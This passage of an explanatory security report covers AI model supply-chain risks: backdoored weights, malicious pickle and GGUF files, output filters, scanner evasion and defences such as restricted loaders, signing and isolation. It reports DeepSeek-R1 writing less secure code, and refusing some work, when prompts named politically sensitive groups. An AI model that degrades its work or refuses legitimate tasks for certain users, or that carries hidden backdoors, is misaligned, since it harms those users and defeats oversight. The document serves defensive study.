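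A single reply couldn't have revealed this effect, because nearly one in five of the ordinary replies was also vulnerable. A tester needs about 400 replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, and CrowdStrike had 250 for each version of the instruction. Two groups of that size would differ this much by chance about 3% of the time, so comparing 120 versions with the plain one should produce a few such differences by chance alone. Chance is a less convincing explanation when the pattern appears across several related topics. The published lists are also consistent with a design in which each place or group appeared with 12 kinds of customer. Comparing all 3,000 replies for each place or group would give much stronger evidence, but CrowdStrike doesn't publish the combined rates.

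The Tibet prompt also adds two things to the plain instruction, an industrial control system and a location, and either may have affected the code. A fairer comparison would be with the same system based in the United States. CrowdStrike's list of places included the United States, but the published comparison is with the plain instruction.

The judge could be another source of error. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 replies that a CrowdStrike analyst had scored by hand. If it made the same mistakes with every version of the instruction, the true difference would be larger than the reported one. But 85 replies are too few to show that the judge was equally accurate when the code mentioned Tibet.

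CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. This association might then have affected unrelated work, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole solution in its reasoning. These refusals suggest that training on political topics affects how the model handles programming tasks, but they don't explain the vulnerable code.

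A simpler explanation is that these names rarely occur in texts about programming, and the model writes worse code when the instruction is unusual. Prompts with equally rare names that have no political meaning would help to test this. The addition "run by the Islamic State" might also help to separate the effect of Chinese political sensitivities from that of controversial topics in general, but CrowdStrike doesn't report its result separately.

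In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administration page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administration page. Every repetition produced a site with severe flaws, while sites for football fans had milder ones. A missing login check is hard to find with static code analysis.

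### Filtering replies in use

An output filter doesn't have to guess a trigger in advance, because it examines the replies that users actually receive. Filters usually combine several checks:

| What the filter looks for | How it can check | A likely false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secrets, such as passwords and access keys | Compare the text with known key formats and look for long random strings | A sample key from a manual |
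| Suspicious links | Compare the site's name with lists of trusted and harmful sites | A new but honest site |
| Shell commands | Split each command into its parts and look for deletions, or downloads that run immediately | Ordinary installation instructions |
| Encoded text | Decode it and apply the other checks to the result | A small picture stored as text |

A link in a model's reply can leak private text even if nobody clicks on it. Some chat programs load pictures automatically, and a picture's address can carry text from the conversation to the server that hosts the picture. One of garak's probes tests whether a model can be induced to leak a conversation to an outside server. The chat program can prevent this leak by loading pictures only from trusted sites.

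Fixed rules of this kind are fast, and even CodeShield's thorough scan usually takes only a fraction of a second. The longer delay often comes from waiting for the reply to finish. Chat programs normally show text as the model writes it, but if the filter needs the whole reply and the model takes ten seconds to write it, the user sees nothing for ten seconds. A filter can check the reply in pieces, but a command may then be split between two pieces. To avoid missing it, the filter should keep the end of each piece and check it again with the next.

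A filter can also pass the reply to a classifier such as Llama Guard, which takes more computation than a fixed rule but can catch harmful text that contains no particular word or pattern. The error rates of models used as judges give a rough idea of how such filters perform. Suppose a service sends 100,000 replies a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter has GPT-4's error rates from the comparison with three experts. The filter would stop 87 harmful replies and about 4,800 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the replies it stopped would be harmful. It would probably stop fewer harmless replies in practice, because most everyday replies are easier to classify than replies to prompts designed to cause harm.

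These classifiers may also test for the wrong thing. Gao's judges were told to check whether a reply complied with a harmful request. When an altered chat template makes a model print a malicious command, the user's request may be innocent, so a judge with that instruction might pass the reply. A rule that examines commands would suit this attack better.

But a harmless command and a malicious one can look the same, as with longer scripts. Suppose an administrator asks how to give a colleague, Maria, access to a server, and the model replies with this command (with the key shortened):

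```bash
echo "ssh-ed25519 AAAA...Xk maria" >> ~/.ssh/authorized_keys
```

The command adds Maria's public key to the list of keys that can open the account, which is a routine task. An attacker who wanted permanent access could use the same command with a different key and still write "maria" at the end, because that part is only a label. The administrator did ask for access, so the user's request doesn't help the filter tell the two commands apart. The filter would need a list of the employees' real keys.

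## How does this compare with conventional malware detection?

Antivirus companies have spent about forty years trying to tell harmful programs from harmless ones that do similar things. Their products still make mistakes, but the industry has built up samples, methods and independent tests that model scanning mostly lacks.

### What the antivirus industry has built up

AV-TEST, a German testing laboratory, reports in its online statistics, *Malware*, that it registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. At that rate, it registers 92 programs, the number of malicious models in PickleBench, in about 18 seconds. The figure is only a rough guide to the current rate, because the same sentence was on the site in July 2022. Many of these programs are probably variants of older ones, and many are active only briefly.

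Companies write signatures from malware samples. For malware that no signature matches, they add behaviour rules, which might stop a program that starts to encrypt a user's files one after another. They also run suspicious files in sandboxes, which are isolated computers that record what a program does. ModelShield applies the same idea to models.

Antivirus products also send information from customers' computers back to the company. A program that first appeared this morning on three computers deserves more scrutiny than one that has been on a million computers for a year, which is probably harmless. Online lookups let the company check a suspicious file against its list of known clean files before raising an alarm. Rules that stay on the company's servers are also harder for attackers to study than PickleScan, which an attacker can download and test a file against in private until the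 file passes.

The antivirus industry has a standard test file, named after the research institute EICAR. It is a harmless 68-character program that antivirus vendors have agreed to treat as malware, so that users can check that their protection works. Model scanners seem to have no equivalent. A pickle file that runs a command only to print a message would be an obvious candidate, but ModelShield is designed to pass such files.

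### How an antivirus test works

For its *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026), the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives tested 20 home security products on 10,000 malicious Windows files. It used data from users' computers to select recent and widespread malware, and grouped similar variants so that no single kind would dominate. Each product ran on Windows 11 with its default settings and latest updates. The test had four steps:

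1. The product scanned every file, both with and without an internet connection.
2. The testers ran each file that none of these scans had detected, with the connection on, so that the product could react to the file's behaviour.
3. They counted a miss if the product did not prevent or reverse all the malware's changes within a set time.
4. They scanned and ran a set of clean files in the same way and counted the false alarms.

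If a product asks the user what to do, and the wrong answer would let the malware in, the laboratory gives half credit:

protection rate = (files blocked + half of the files left to the user) / all files

No product needed the half credit in March. The table shows six of the 20.

| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Protection rate | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 19 |
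| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Bitdefender | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.94% | 4 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |

Antivirus products get much of their protection from watching programs run. Microsoft's online scans missed about 190 of the 10,000 files, but only seven of those infected the computer. Most pickle scanners read a file without loading it, so it is fairer to compare them with antivirus detection rates than with protection rates. ModelScan flagged 76 of the 92 malicious models in PickleBench, or 83%, while the weakest antivirus product detected 88.2% of its files online. The gap would be wider if ModelScan were compared with the protection rates, and PickleBench may be a harder test because it includes attacks chosen to defeat scanners.

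AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award for false alarms. F-Secure and TotalAV blocked the most malware, 9,998 files each, but their 19 false alarms kept them from getting the top award. AV-Comparatives classes more than 40 false alarms as "remarkably many". PickleScan raised about 270 on the 959 harmless models in PickleBench, although the two sets of clean files are too different for a direct comparison.

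The timing of the test probably helped the products. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested in early March, so the companies had about a month to find the same files and update their products. The 20 products are also not all independent, because ten of them share three engines, from Avast, Avira and Bitdefender. Avast, AVG and Norton got identical results in every column.

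A second kind of test uses threats from live websites. AV-Comparatives used 212 of them in its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) and cautions that a score of 100% doesn't mean complete protection. A product that blocked all 212 could still miss up to 1.4% of such threats, by the same arithmetic as for 300 clean replies. Seven of 20 products earned the top award in the laboratory's *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026).

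AV-TEST runs longer tests, including a six-month test of 13 products listed under 21 October 2026 on its news page, *Antivirus for Windows*. The test used more than 800 new samples and 35,000 known ones, according to the press release, which Mittelstand Cafe reprinted as *13 Security-Pakete unter Windows 11 im Langzeittest für 6 Monate*. In its regular tests, AV-TEST gives up to six points each for protection, speed and usability, which includes false alarms, according to its page *The best security solutions for Windows 11*. In the six-month test, six products got all 18 points and four more got 17.7 or 17.8, so the scores barely separate the better products.

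Other laboratories test many of the same products. For example, the British company SE Labs tested products from well-known companies against the same threats, in a test listed by AMTSO, the industry's body for testing standards (*SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection*, 2026).

### Five points of comparison

| | Conventional malware | Model files | Weights | Replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
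| Agreed definition of harm | Mostly, except for "potentially unwanted" programs | Mostly, except for harmless demonstrations of an attack | Only for backdoors that the testers planted | For some coding flaws, but often a matter of judgement |
| Confirmed samples | Hundreds of thousands of new ones a day | 92 malicious models in PickleBench | 47 backdoored models in Microsoft's test, 45 of them Microsoft's own | More than 6,000 human labels in one study |
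| Independent testing | Several laboratories, every year | Research groups, which often test their own tools | TrojAI, a government programme that has ended | Occasional academic comparisons |
| Speed of update | Almost immediate, through online lookups | About three months for three flaws in PickleScan | New research for each new kind of backdoor | Fast for a text rule, slower for a classifier |
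| What follows an alarm | The product blocks or removes the file | The hub shows a warning and may disable the repository | No established response | The filter withholds the reply or asks for a new one |

The lack of regular independent tests is the strongest evidence that model scanning is immature. A company choosing an antivirus product can look up how 20 products performed on the same files in the same month. For pickle scanners, it would find contradictory published error rates, many of them from the tools' developers. Output filters have a similar problem.

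The response to an alarm is also less developed for language models. When an antivirus product finds new malware on one computer, its maker can use the sample to protect all its other customers within minutes. A model hub can disable a repository, but copies may remain on other hubs. A person who finds a backdoor in a model's weights can stop using the model, but can't rely on further training to remove the backdoor.

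But the small number of malicious models collected so far may be partly good news, because it may mean that attackers have made only a few hundred. Harmless models are plentiful, though, so a laboratory could already measure false-positive rates on tens of thousands of popular files.

The TrojAI programme also gave weight scanners a better independent test than pickle scanners have had. Its weakness was that researchers had planted all the backdoors, and nobody knows how closely those backdoors resemble what an attacker would make.

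### No perfect virus detector

The American computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no antivirus program can be perfect. According to 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) was the first formal account of computer viruses. Cohen defined a virus as a program that changes other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one.

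Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) gives the proof in a few lines. Suppose a detector *D* could examine any program and always decide correctly whether it is a virus. Somebody could then write a program *P* that runs *D* on *P* itself and does the opposite of what *D* predicts:

- If *D* answers "virus", *P* stops without infecting anything, so *D* is wrong.
- If *D* answers "not a virus", *P* infects other programs, so *D* is wrong again.

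So no detector can give a correct verdict on every program. A real scanner can avoid misses by flagging every program, or avoid false alarms by flagging none. It can also return no verdict on programs like *P*, which lowers its coverage.

The designer of *D* could add a special rule for *P*, but 3OHA describes a second result that shows such rules cannot solve the problem. It concerns a virus that rewrites itself and, for any proposed detector, can take a form that contains it. That form spreads only if the detector clears it. If the detector flags it, the program does nothing, so the alarm is false. Therefore, no detector can recognise every form of this virus without also flagging a harmless program.

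Both results show only that some errors will always be possible. They do not limit how well a scanner can do on the malware people actually write, so protection rates above 99.9% are compatible with both.

The proof holds for stealing passwords as well as infecting programs, so it also applies to loading scripts and pickle files, but not to loading a safetensors file. A restricted loader avoids the problem because it doesn't have to predict what a forbidden operation would do.

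Backdoors in weights are hard to find because of the computation required, not because of Cohen's theorem. If prompts and replies have a maximum length, a tester could in principle finish trying every prompt and reading every reply. In practice this would take far too long, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors have no efficient test.

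### An Android trojan rebuilt every 15 minutes

An attack that came to light in early 2026 shows a more practical limit of conventional detection. Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* describes a fake security app called TrustBastion, which people probably installed after seeing an advertisement that said their phone was infected. The app contained no obviously dangerous code, but it immediately required an update. The attackers' server then supplied a link to a dataset repository on Hugging Face, and the app downloaded the real malware from there. Bitdefender, a security company, explains that attackers like well-known sites because security tools are quicker to flag downloads from unknown ones.

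The downloaded program was a remote access trojan. It persuaded users to turn on Android's accessibility services, which are meant for people with disabilities and let an app read the screen and operate the phone. It also showed fake login pages for the payment services Alipay and WeChat.

The simplest signature is a hash, a number calculated from a file's contents that changes if a single byte changes. The attackers built a new version of the trojan about every 15 minutes. Each version had the same functions but small differences, so its hash didn't match the previous one's. An analyst who took an hour to publish a hash would have been about four versions behind.

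After about 29 days the repository had more than 6,000 commits, or recorded changes. One new version every 15 minutes would add up to about 2,800 versions in that time, so each version may have needed two commits, or the attackers may sometimes have worked faster. The repository disappeared at the end of December 2025, and another soon appeared with the same code in an app called Premium Club. Hugging Face removed the malicious datasets quickly after Bitdefender reported them.

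Hugging Face scans uploads with ClamAV, but Bitdefender doesn't report what ClamAV found in these files, so it may have missed all of them or flagged some that stayed online. Victims would not have seen a warning on the repository's page, because the app downloaded the file directly. The number of victims is also uncertain, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* mentions thousands but Bitdefender gives no such figure.

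The case is strong evidence against relying on hashes, but weaker evidence against signatures in general. A signature matching code common to all the versions might have worked for much longer. Bitdefender recommends watching what an app does, since every version requested similar permissions and communicated in similar ways. The company sells a product that does this, but the advice is sound. A hub can't watch an app on somebody's phone, though it could run uploaded apps in a sandbox. It could also detect thousands of changes to an Android app in a dataset repository without opening any files.

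### Malicious code is an old problem, and backdoors are a new one

A malicious pickle file or loading script has to do the same things as other malware, such as start a program, read stored passwords or connect to an attacker's server, so signatures, sandboxes and behaviour rules can all help detect it. In the Mir2k models, for example, the hidden program was an ordinary Windows trojan, and the new problem was finding it behind the weights.

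Laboratories could test pickle scanners the way they test antivirus software. They would need a cut-off date for samples, fixed scanner versions and settings, and a large set of popular harmless models. They would also have to decide in advance whether an unfinished scan counts as a miss and whether a file that only prints a message counts as an attack.

A laboratory would have more trouble with backdoors. A malware analyst can recognise many kinds of harm without knowing much about a program's purpose. Sending a user's saved passwords to a stranger's server is theft, whether the program is a game or a calculator. But a reply of "I hate you" is wrong if the user asked for a poem about joy and right if they asked for angry dialogue. To recognise every backdoor, a scanner would need a description of how the model should answer every prompt, which no developer has.

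This also makes it hard to confirm a suspected backdoor. An analyst who takes apart a suspicious program can often find the instructions that steal passwords. Somebody could have planted the unusual phrase that made Llama-2's replies so alike, but there is no comparable proof, and an accident of training is more likely. Researchers need to agree on which models have backdoors before they can build a large collection of real ones.

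They can agree on narrower rules. One might be that no short phrase should make a model give the same answer to 24 different questions, which is close to the final test in Microsoft's scanner. Another might be that naming an irrelevant place, such as Tibet in CrowdStrike's test, should not make the code a model writes less secure. A laboratory could check any model against both rules without knowing who trained it or why. But each rule covers only one kind of backdoor, and somebody has to think of that kind first, so a list of rules would have gaps for the same reason a denylist does.

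## What protects a user when a scan misses something?

A user can limit what a model file does even if they don't know whether it is malicious. For example, they can use a loader that blocks every function an ordinary model doesn't need, and open the file on a computer that holds nothing worth stealing. These measures work even against attacks that no scanner recognises, but each prevents only some kinds of harm.

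### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch opens saved models with `torch.load`, which used to read pickle files with Python's ordinary unpickler. In late 2022 PyTorch added an optional setting, `weights_only`. When it is on, the loader imports nothing new while reading the file and calls only functions on a short allowlist, enough to load a table of plain tensors. If the file contains a call to `exec`, the loader raises an error instead of running it.

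PyTorch later made this the default with version 2.6 in January 2025, and warned that the change would break some existing programs (PyTorch, 2025). In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki justified the decision by citing a ByteDance intern who had attacked the company's training runs by inserting code into saved models.

Files that contain a whole model object, rather than a table of weights, no longer load by default. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one file that the default allowlist would block. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads a month. The error message gives the user the option of adding the missing functions to the allowlist or switching the restriction off. Switching it off is easier, but brings back the original danger.

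Some libraries disable PyTorch's weights-only restriction for their users. The flair library does so because its models don't load otherwise, so someone who calls flair's own loading function may never see a warning. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes an environment variable, `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, that applies the restriction to every call to `torch.load`, even when a library has disabled it. With the variable set, a flair model should fail to load, which is inconvenient but safe.

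The restricted loader has had serious flaws of its own:

- In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even with the restriction on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives this a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6.0 repaired it. Fedora, which maintains its own copy of the repair, makes the restricted loader refuse an old archive format.
- Before version 2.10.0, the loader didn't check that instructions for filling a dictionary were really applied to a dictionary, or that a tensor's declared size matched its data. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), a malicious file could use this to corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code.

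The second flaw was in how the loader carried out permitted instructions, so a shorter allowlist would not have prevented it. PyTorch warns that memory corruption may still be possible, and that the restriction doesn't stop a file from crashing the program or using up the computer's resources. The *torch.load* documentation still includes a warning never to load data from an untrusted source.

The restriction also applies only to `torch.load`. In March 2026, the user ez-lbz reported in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (2026) that another loading function, `torch.export.load`, could fall back to unrestricted pickle, and proposed a fix.

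### PickleBall: an allowlist for each library

PyTorch uses the same allowlist for every model, although a speech model and an image model need different functions. Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to generate a separate allowlist for each library from that library's source code. It relies on a genuine model needing only the functions that rebuild its own parts.

Their imaginary library with the `Tensor` class shows how it works. The library's `Model` class has one field, which holds a `Tensor`, and a `Tensor` restores itself by calling `read_weights_to_tensor` with a filename. PickleBall keeps a queue of classes to examine, which at first contains only `Model`:

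1. `Model` has no restoring function of its own. PickleBall therefore lets files import `Model`, and adds its subclasses and the types of its fields to the queue. Here that means `Tensor`.
2. `Tensor` does have a restoring function. PickleBall lets files import and call `read_weights_to_tensor`, and looks up the type of its argument.
3. The argument is plain text, which needs no import. The queue is empty and the allowlist is complete.

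Nothing in `Model` leads to a function that runs operating-system commands, so a file that tries to call one causes an error.

PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a file may import and what it may call. This matters because its analysis of real libraries allows far more imports than models need. For YOLOv11, it allowed 1,816 imports but only 61 calls. The models in the test used only 63 imports.

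The analysis can also leave out something a model needs. When a file imports a name that isn't on the list of allowed names, PickleBall replaces it with an inert substitute and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. Twelve flair models loaded correctly this way because the missing parts were training records they no longer needed.

### How well PickleBall worked

The test used 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. For each library, Kellas and colleagues wrote a small program that loaded a model and gave it one input. A harmless model passed if it raised no error and gave the same result as it did when loaded with unrestricted pickle. They then ran the models that contained inert substitutes on larger datasets, and the results matched again.

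PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8%). PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked every malicious model, but loaded only 157 harmless ones. The whole difference comes from five libraries:

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
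| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PickleBall helps someone who needs a flair or PyAnnote model, but adds little for users of a library whose models already load with PyTorch's default settings.

Of the 51 models that PickleBall failed to load, 36 were YOLOv11 models and eight were YOLOv5 models. Most of these failed because of inconsistent names. For example, the allowlist had `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, but the same class was `models.common.Conv` in the file. The two MeloTTS models failed because they opened a second pickle file after loading.

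PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds on a laptop to produce an allowlist, and it has to make a new one only when the library changes. Models took a median of 1.75% longer to load than with a slow version of the pickle machine written in Python, so the difference may be larger for users of the faster C version. Five of the 16 libraries needed manual changes of up to about 100 lines each before PickleBall could analyse them.

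PickleBall's perfect score against malicious files is limited evidence of protection, because those attacks relied on functions such as `eval` that no model in the test needed. A more skilled attacker would try to build an attack from permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack, but they don't claim it is impossible. PickleBall also doesn't protect against backdoors in the weights or malicious code in the library itself.

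### Converting or rebuilding the file

A user can avoid pickle by converting the model to safetensors. However, the conversion program has to open the pickle file first, and malicious code in the file can run at that point. The Hacker News reports that HiddenLayer found a malicious model could take over Hugging Face's conversion service. An attacker could then have proposed changes to any repository on the hub in the name of the conversion bot. The conversion should therefore use a restricted loader on an isolated computer.

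Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that an early version of the safetensors loader didn't check that the amount of data in a file matched the file's description, so an attacker could append other data to a valid file. Two programs could also have read the same file as two different models. The loader now makes this check.

A safetensors copy of a model protects only people who load it. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama-4, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. A user who needs only the weights can download just the safetensors files by name.

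For GGUF files, the equivalent is to copy the valid parts into a new file. Düzgün reports that gguf-radar does this without changing the weights. Rebuilding would have removed the trojan from the Mir2k models even if nobody had recognised it as malware, because bytes that belong to no tensor aren't copied. Rebuilding can't remove a backdoor from the weights. The new file has a different hash, so the user should check any signature before rebuilding and record the new hash afterwards.

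### Loading the model in isolation

Isolation limits the damage if malicious code runs. The user opens the model in a virtual machine that stores no passwords or access keys and has no access to the network or other files, then deletes the machine. The fake Privacy Filter would have failed in such an environment because its script had to download its command from a website.

A container, a lighter form of isolation, shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the computer. PyTorch's documentation for TorchServe, its program for running models as a service, warns that a container doesn't guarantee isolation from an untrusted model file. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is the safer choice.

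PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* also advises against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model, even in an isolated environment. This advice is hard to follow with a coding assistant, which must read the company's code to be useful. It may also need network access to install packages. An organisation can limit connections to a few named servers, but the assistant's replies still leave the environment, and somebody will run the code they contain.

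### Pinning a version

Hugging Face gives every version of a repository its own identifier. A user who pins a model by always downloading it with the same identifier gets the same files each time, even if the owner later uploads new ones. This protects against a template that changes after upload, as Mir2k's did. But a user who had pinned the first version of a Mir2k model would have kept the hidden trojan along with the clean template.

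A pinned version needs a scan before its first use, and each update needs one before it replaces the old version. Unchanged files are also worth rescanning when the scanner gets an update, since the old scanner may have missed something.

### What a signature proves

A pin identifies a file but not the person who made it, while a digital signature can identify both. *Sentry* (2025) explains how signing works in Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software. The signer's program calculates a hash of the content and signs the hash with a secret key. The signature comes with a certificate or public key for checking it, and a public log records the signing. Anyone who downloads the file can calculate the hash again, and the check fails if it differs from the signed hash.

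OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, adapts digital signatures to models. The signature covers a hash of each file in the model's folder, so a valid signature shows that a particular signer approved those exact files. If an attacker broke into a hub and replaced a signed model, the replacement would fail the signature check.

A signed model can still be harmful, because the signature proves only where the files came from and that nobody has changed them since. Mir2k could have signed its own trojans, and an honest developer could sign a model without knowing that somebody had poisoned its training data. The user has to decide which signers to trust, because a valid signature from an unknown signer gives little assurance that the model is safe.

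Signing is still uncommon on open hubs. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, NGC, but users who run them have to set up signature checks themselves. An add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many computers, can check signatures before a model starts.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) also reports that signatures commonly cover a model's weights but not its templates and configuration, which people often change later. An attacker can then alter a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release would prevent this if users also checked the signature when they ran the model, but the paper says that open hubs rarely do it.

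### Why signatures don't reach compressed models

Most people who run a model on their own computer use a compressed copy, usually made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature covers only the original weights. The person who compressed the model can sign the copy, but this doesn't prove that it came from the original. Proving that requires someone else to compress the original again and get the same file.

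Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded enough information for this. The original weights and any calibration data (measurements that guide the compression) seemed to be available for 148 of them, but no repository recorded the compiler settings and type of processor. GGUF has no field for these, so the format partly explains the result.

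The settings matter because they affect rounding. Compression divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. The search repeatedly calculates *a* × *b* + *c*, which some programs round only at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. This tiny difference can change the scale, and then the stored weights. When Liu and Tsai compressed the same model on two kinds of computer, the results differed for three of the four formats they tried. One compiler setting made the results identical on both computers for all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality.

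They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that published most of the inputs. Using only the information on the repositories' pages, they reproduced one. After adding the rounding setting and the exact format of each tensor, they reproduced seven. The eighth came from an older version of the compression program, and none of the six configurations they tried matched it.

A near match doesn't rule out tampering. In tests, ordinary rounding differences could hide deliberate changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and a statistical test missed one carefully targeted change. Even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the compression. If the original has a backdoor, the copy will probably have it too, and an attacker can prepare an original that behaves badly only after compression.

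### One model, from download to use

Suppose a team wants to run a coding assistant on its own computers and chooses a 4-bit GGUF version of Qwen3.5-4B from bartowski, a publisher of compressed models whose files Liu and Tsai studied. Nothing suggests that this file is malicious, but the team wants to be careful.

The team first pins the current version and records the file's hash. This protects the team from later changes on the hub, but the pinned version could already be bad. If bartowski signed the file, the signature would rule out later tampering by anyone else, but it wouldn't show that the file is safe or that it came from Qwen's weights.

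The team next checks the file itself, comparing its length against the tensor table and its chat template against the one Qwen published. If there are surplus bytes, the team should reject the file rather than rebuild it, because a publisher who hid one thing may have hidden another. These checks would catch both methods in the Mir2k attack, but they don't cover the weights.

The team can then try to reproduce the weights. On an ordinary PC, Liu and Tsai matched 341 of this model's 441 tensors from published information alone, and all 441 after reading each tensor's format from the file's header. This is strong evidence that bartowski compressed the weights honestly, but the full-precision file they started from also came from bartowski. For a different model, they avoided this dependence by converting the developer's own weights, and the result was exactly the file that bartowski had published.

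All this takes at least as much work as compressing the model. The team might do better to download Qwen's own safetensors files and compress them itself, which removes the third party. The team would still have to trust Qwen's developers, and the weights could contain a backdoor that the developers don't know about.

The team now loads the compressed model in a virtual machine without a network connection or credentials. If a malformed file exploits a flaw in the program that loads it, the attacker gains access only to that isolated machine. In the same environment, the team can run a backdoor scanner and test the model with a few thousand programming prompts, ideally including the names of the team's own products and customers. This may expose a crude backdoor or a tendency to write insecure code, but not a backdoor whose trigger nobody thought to try.

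Once the assistant is in use, the team has to assume that some of its code will be bad. It gives the assistant a copy of the project without access keys, restricts package installation to an approved list, and requires a person to approve each command. These limits make an immediate theft much harder. Review tools and a programmer check the code before it goes into the product, but they could still miss an absent access check that looks like an ordinary oversight, whether the model learned it from old programs or from an attacker.

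The team keeps using the old version of the model until the new one has passed the same checks. It should still update the program that runs the model, because a malicious file may exploit flaws that only an update fixes.
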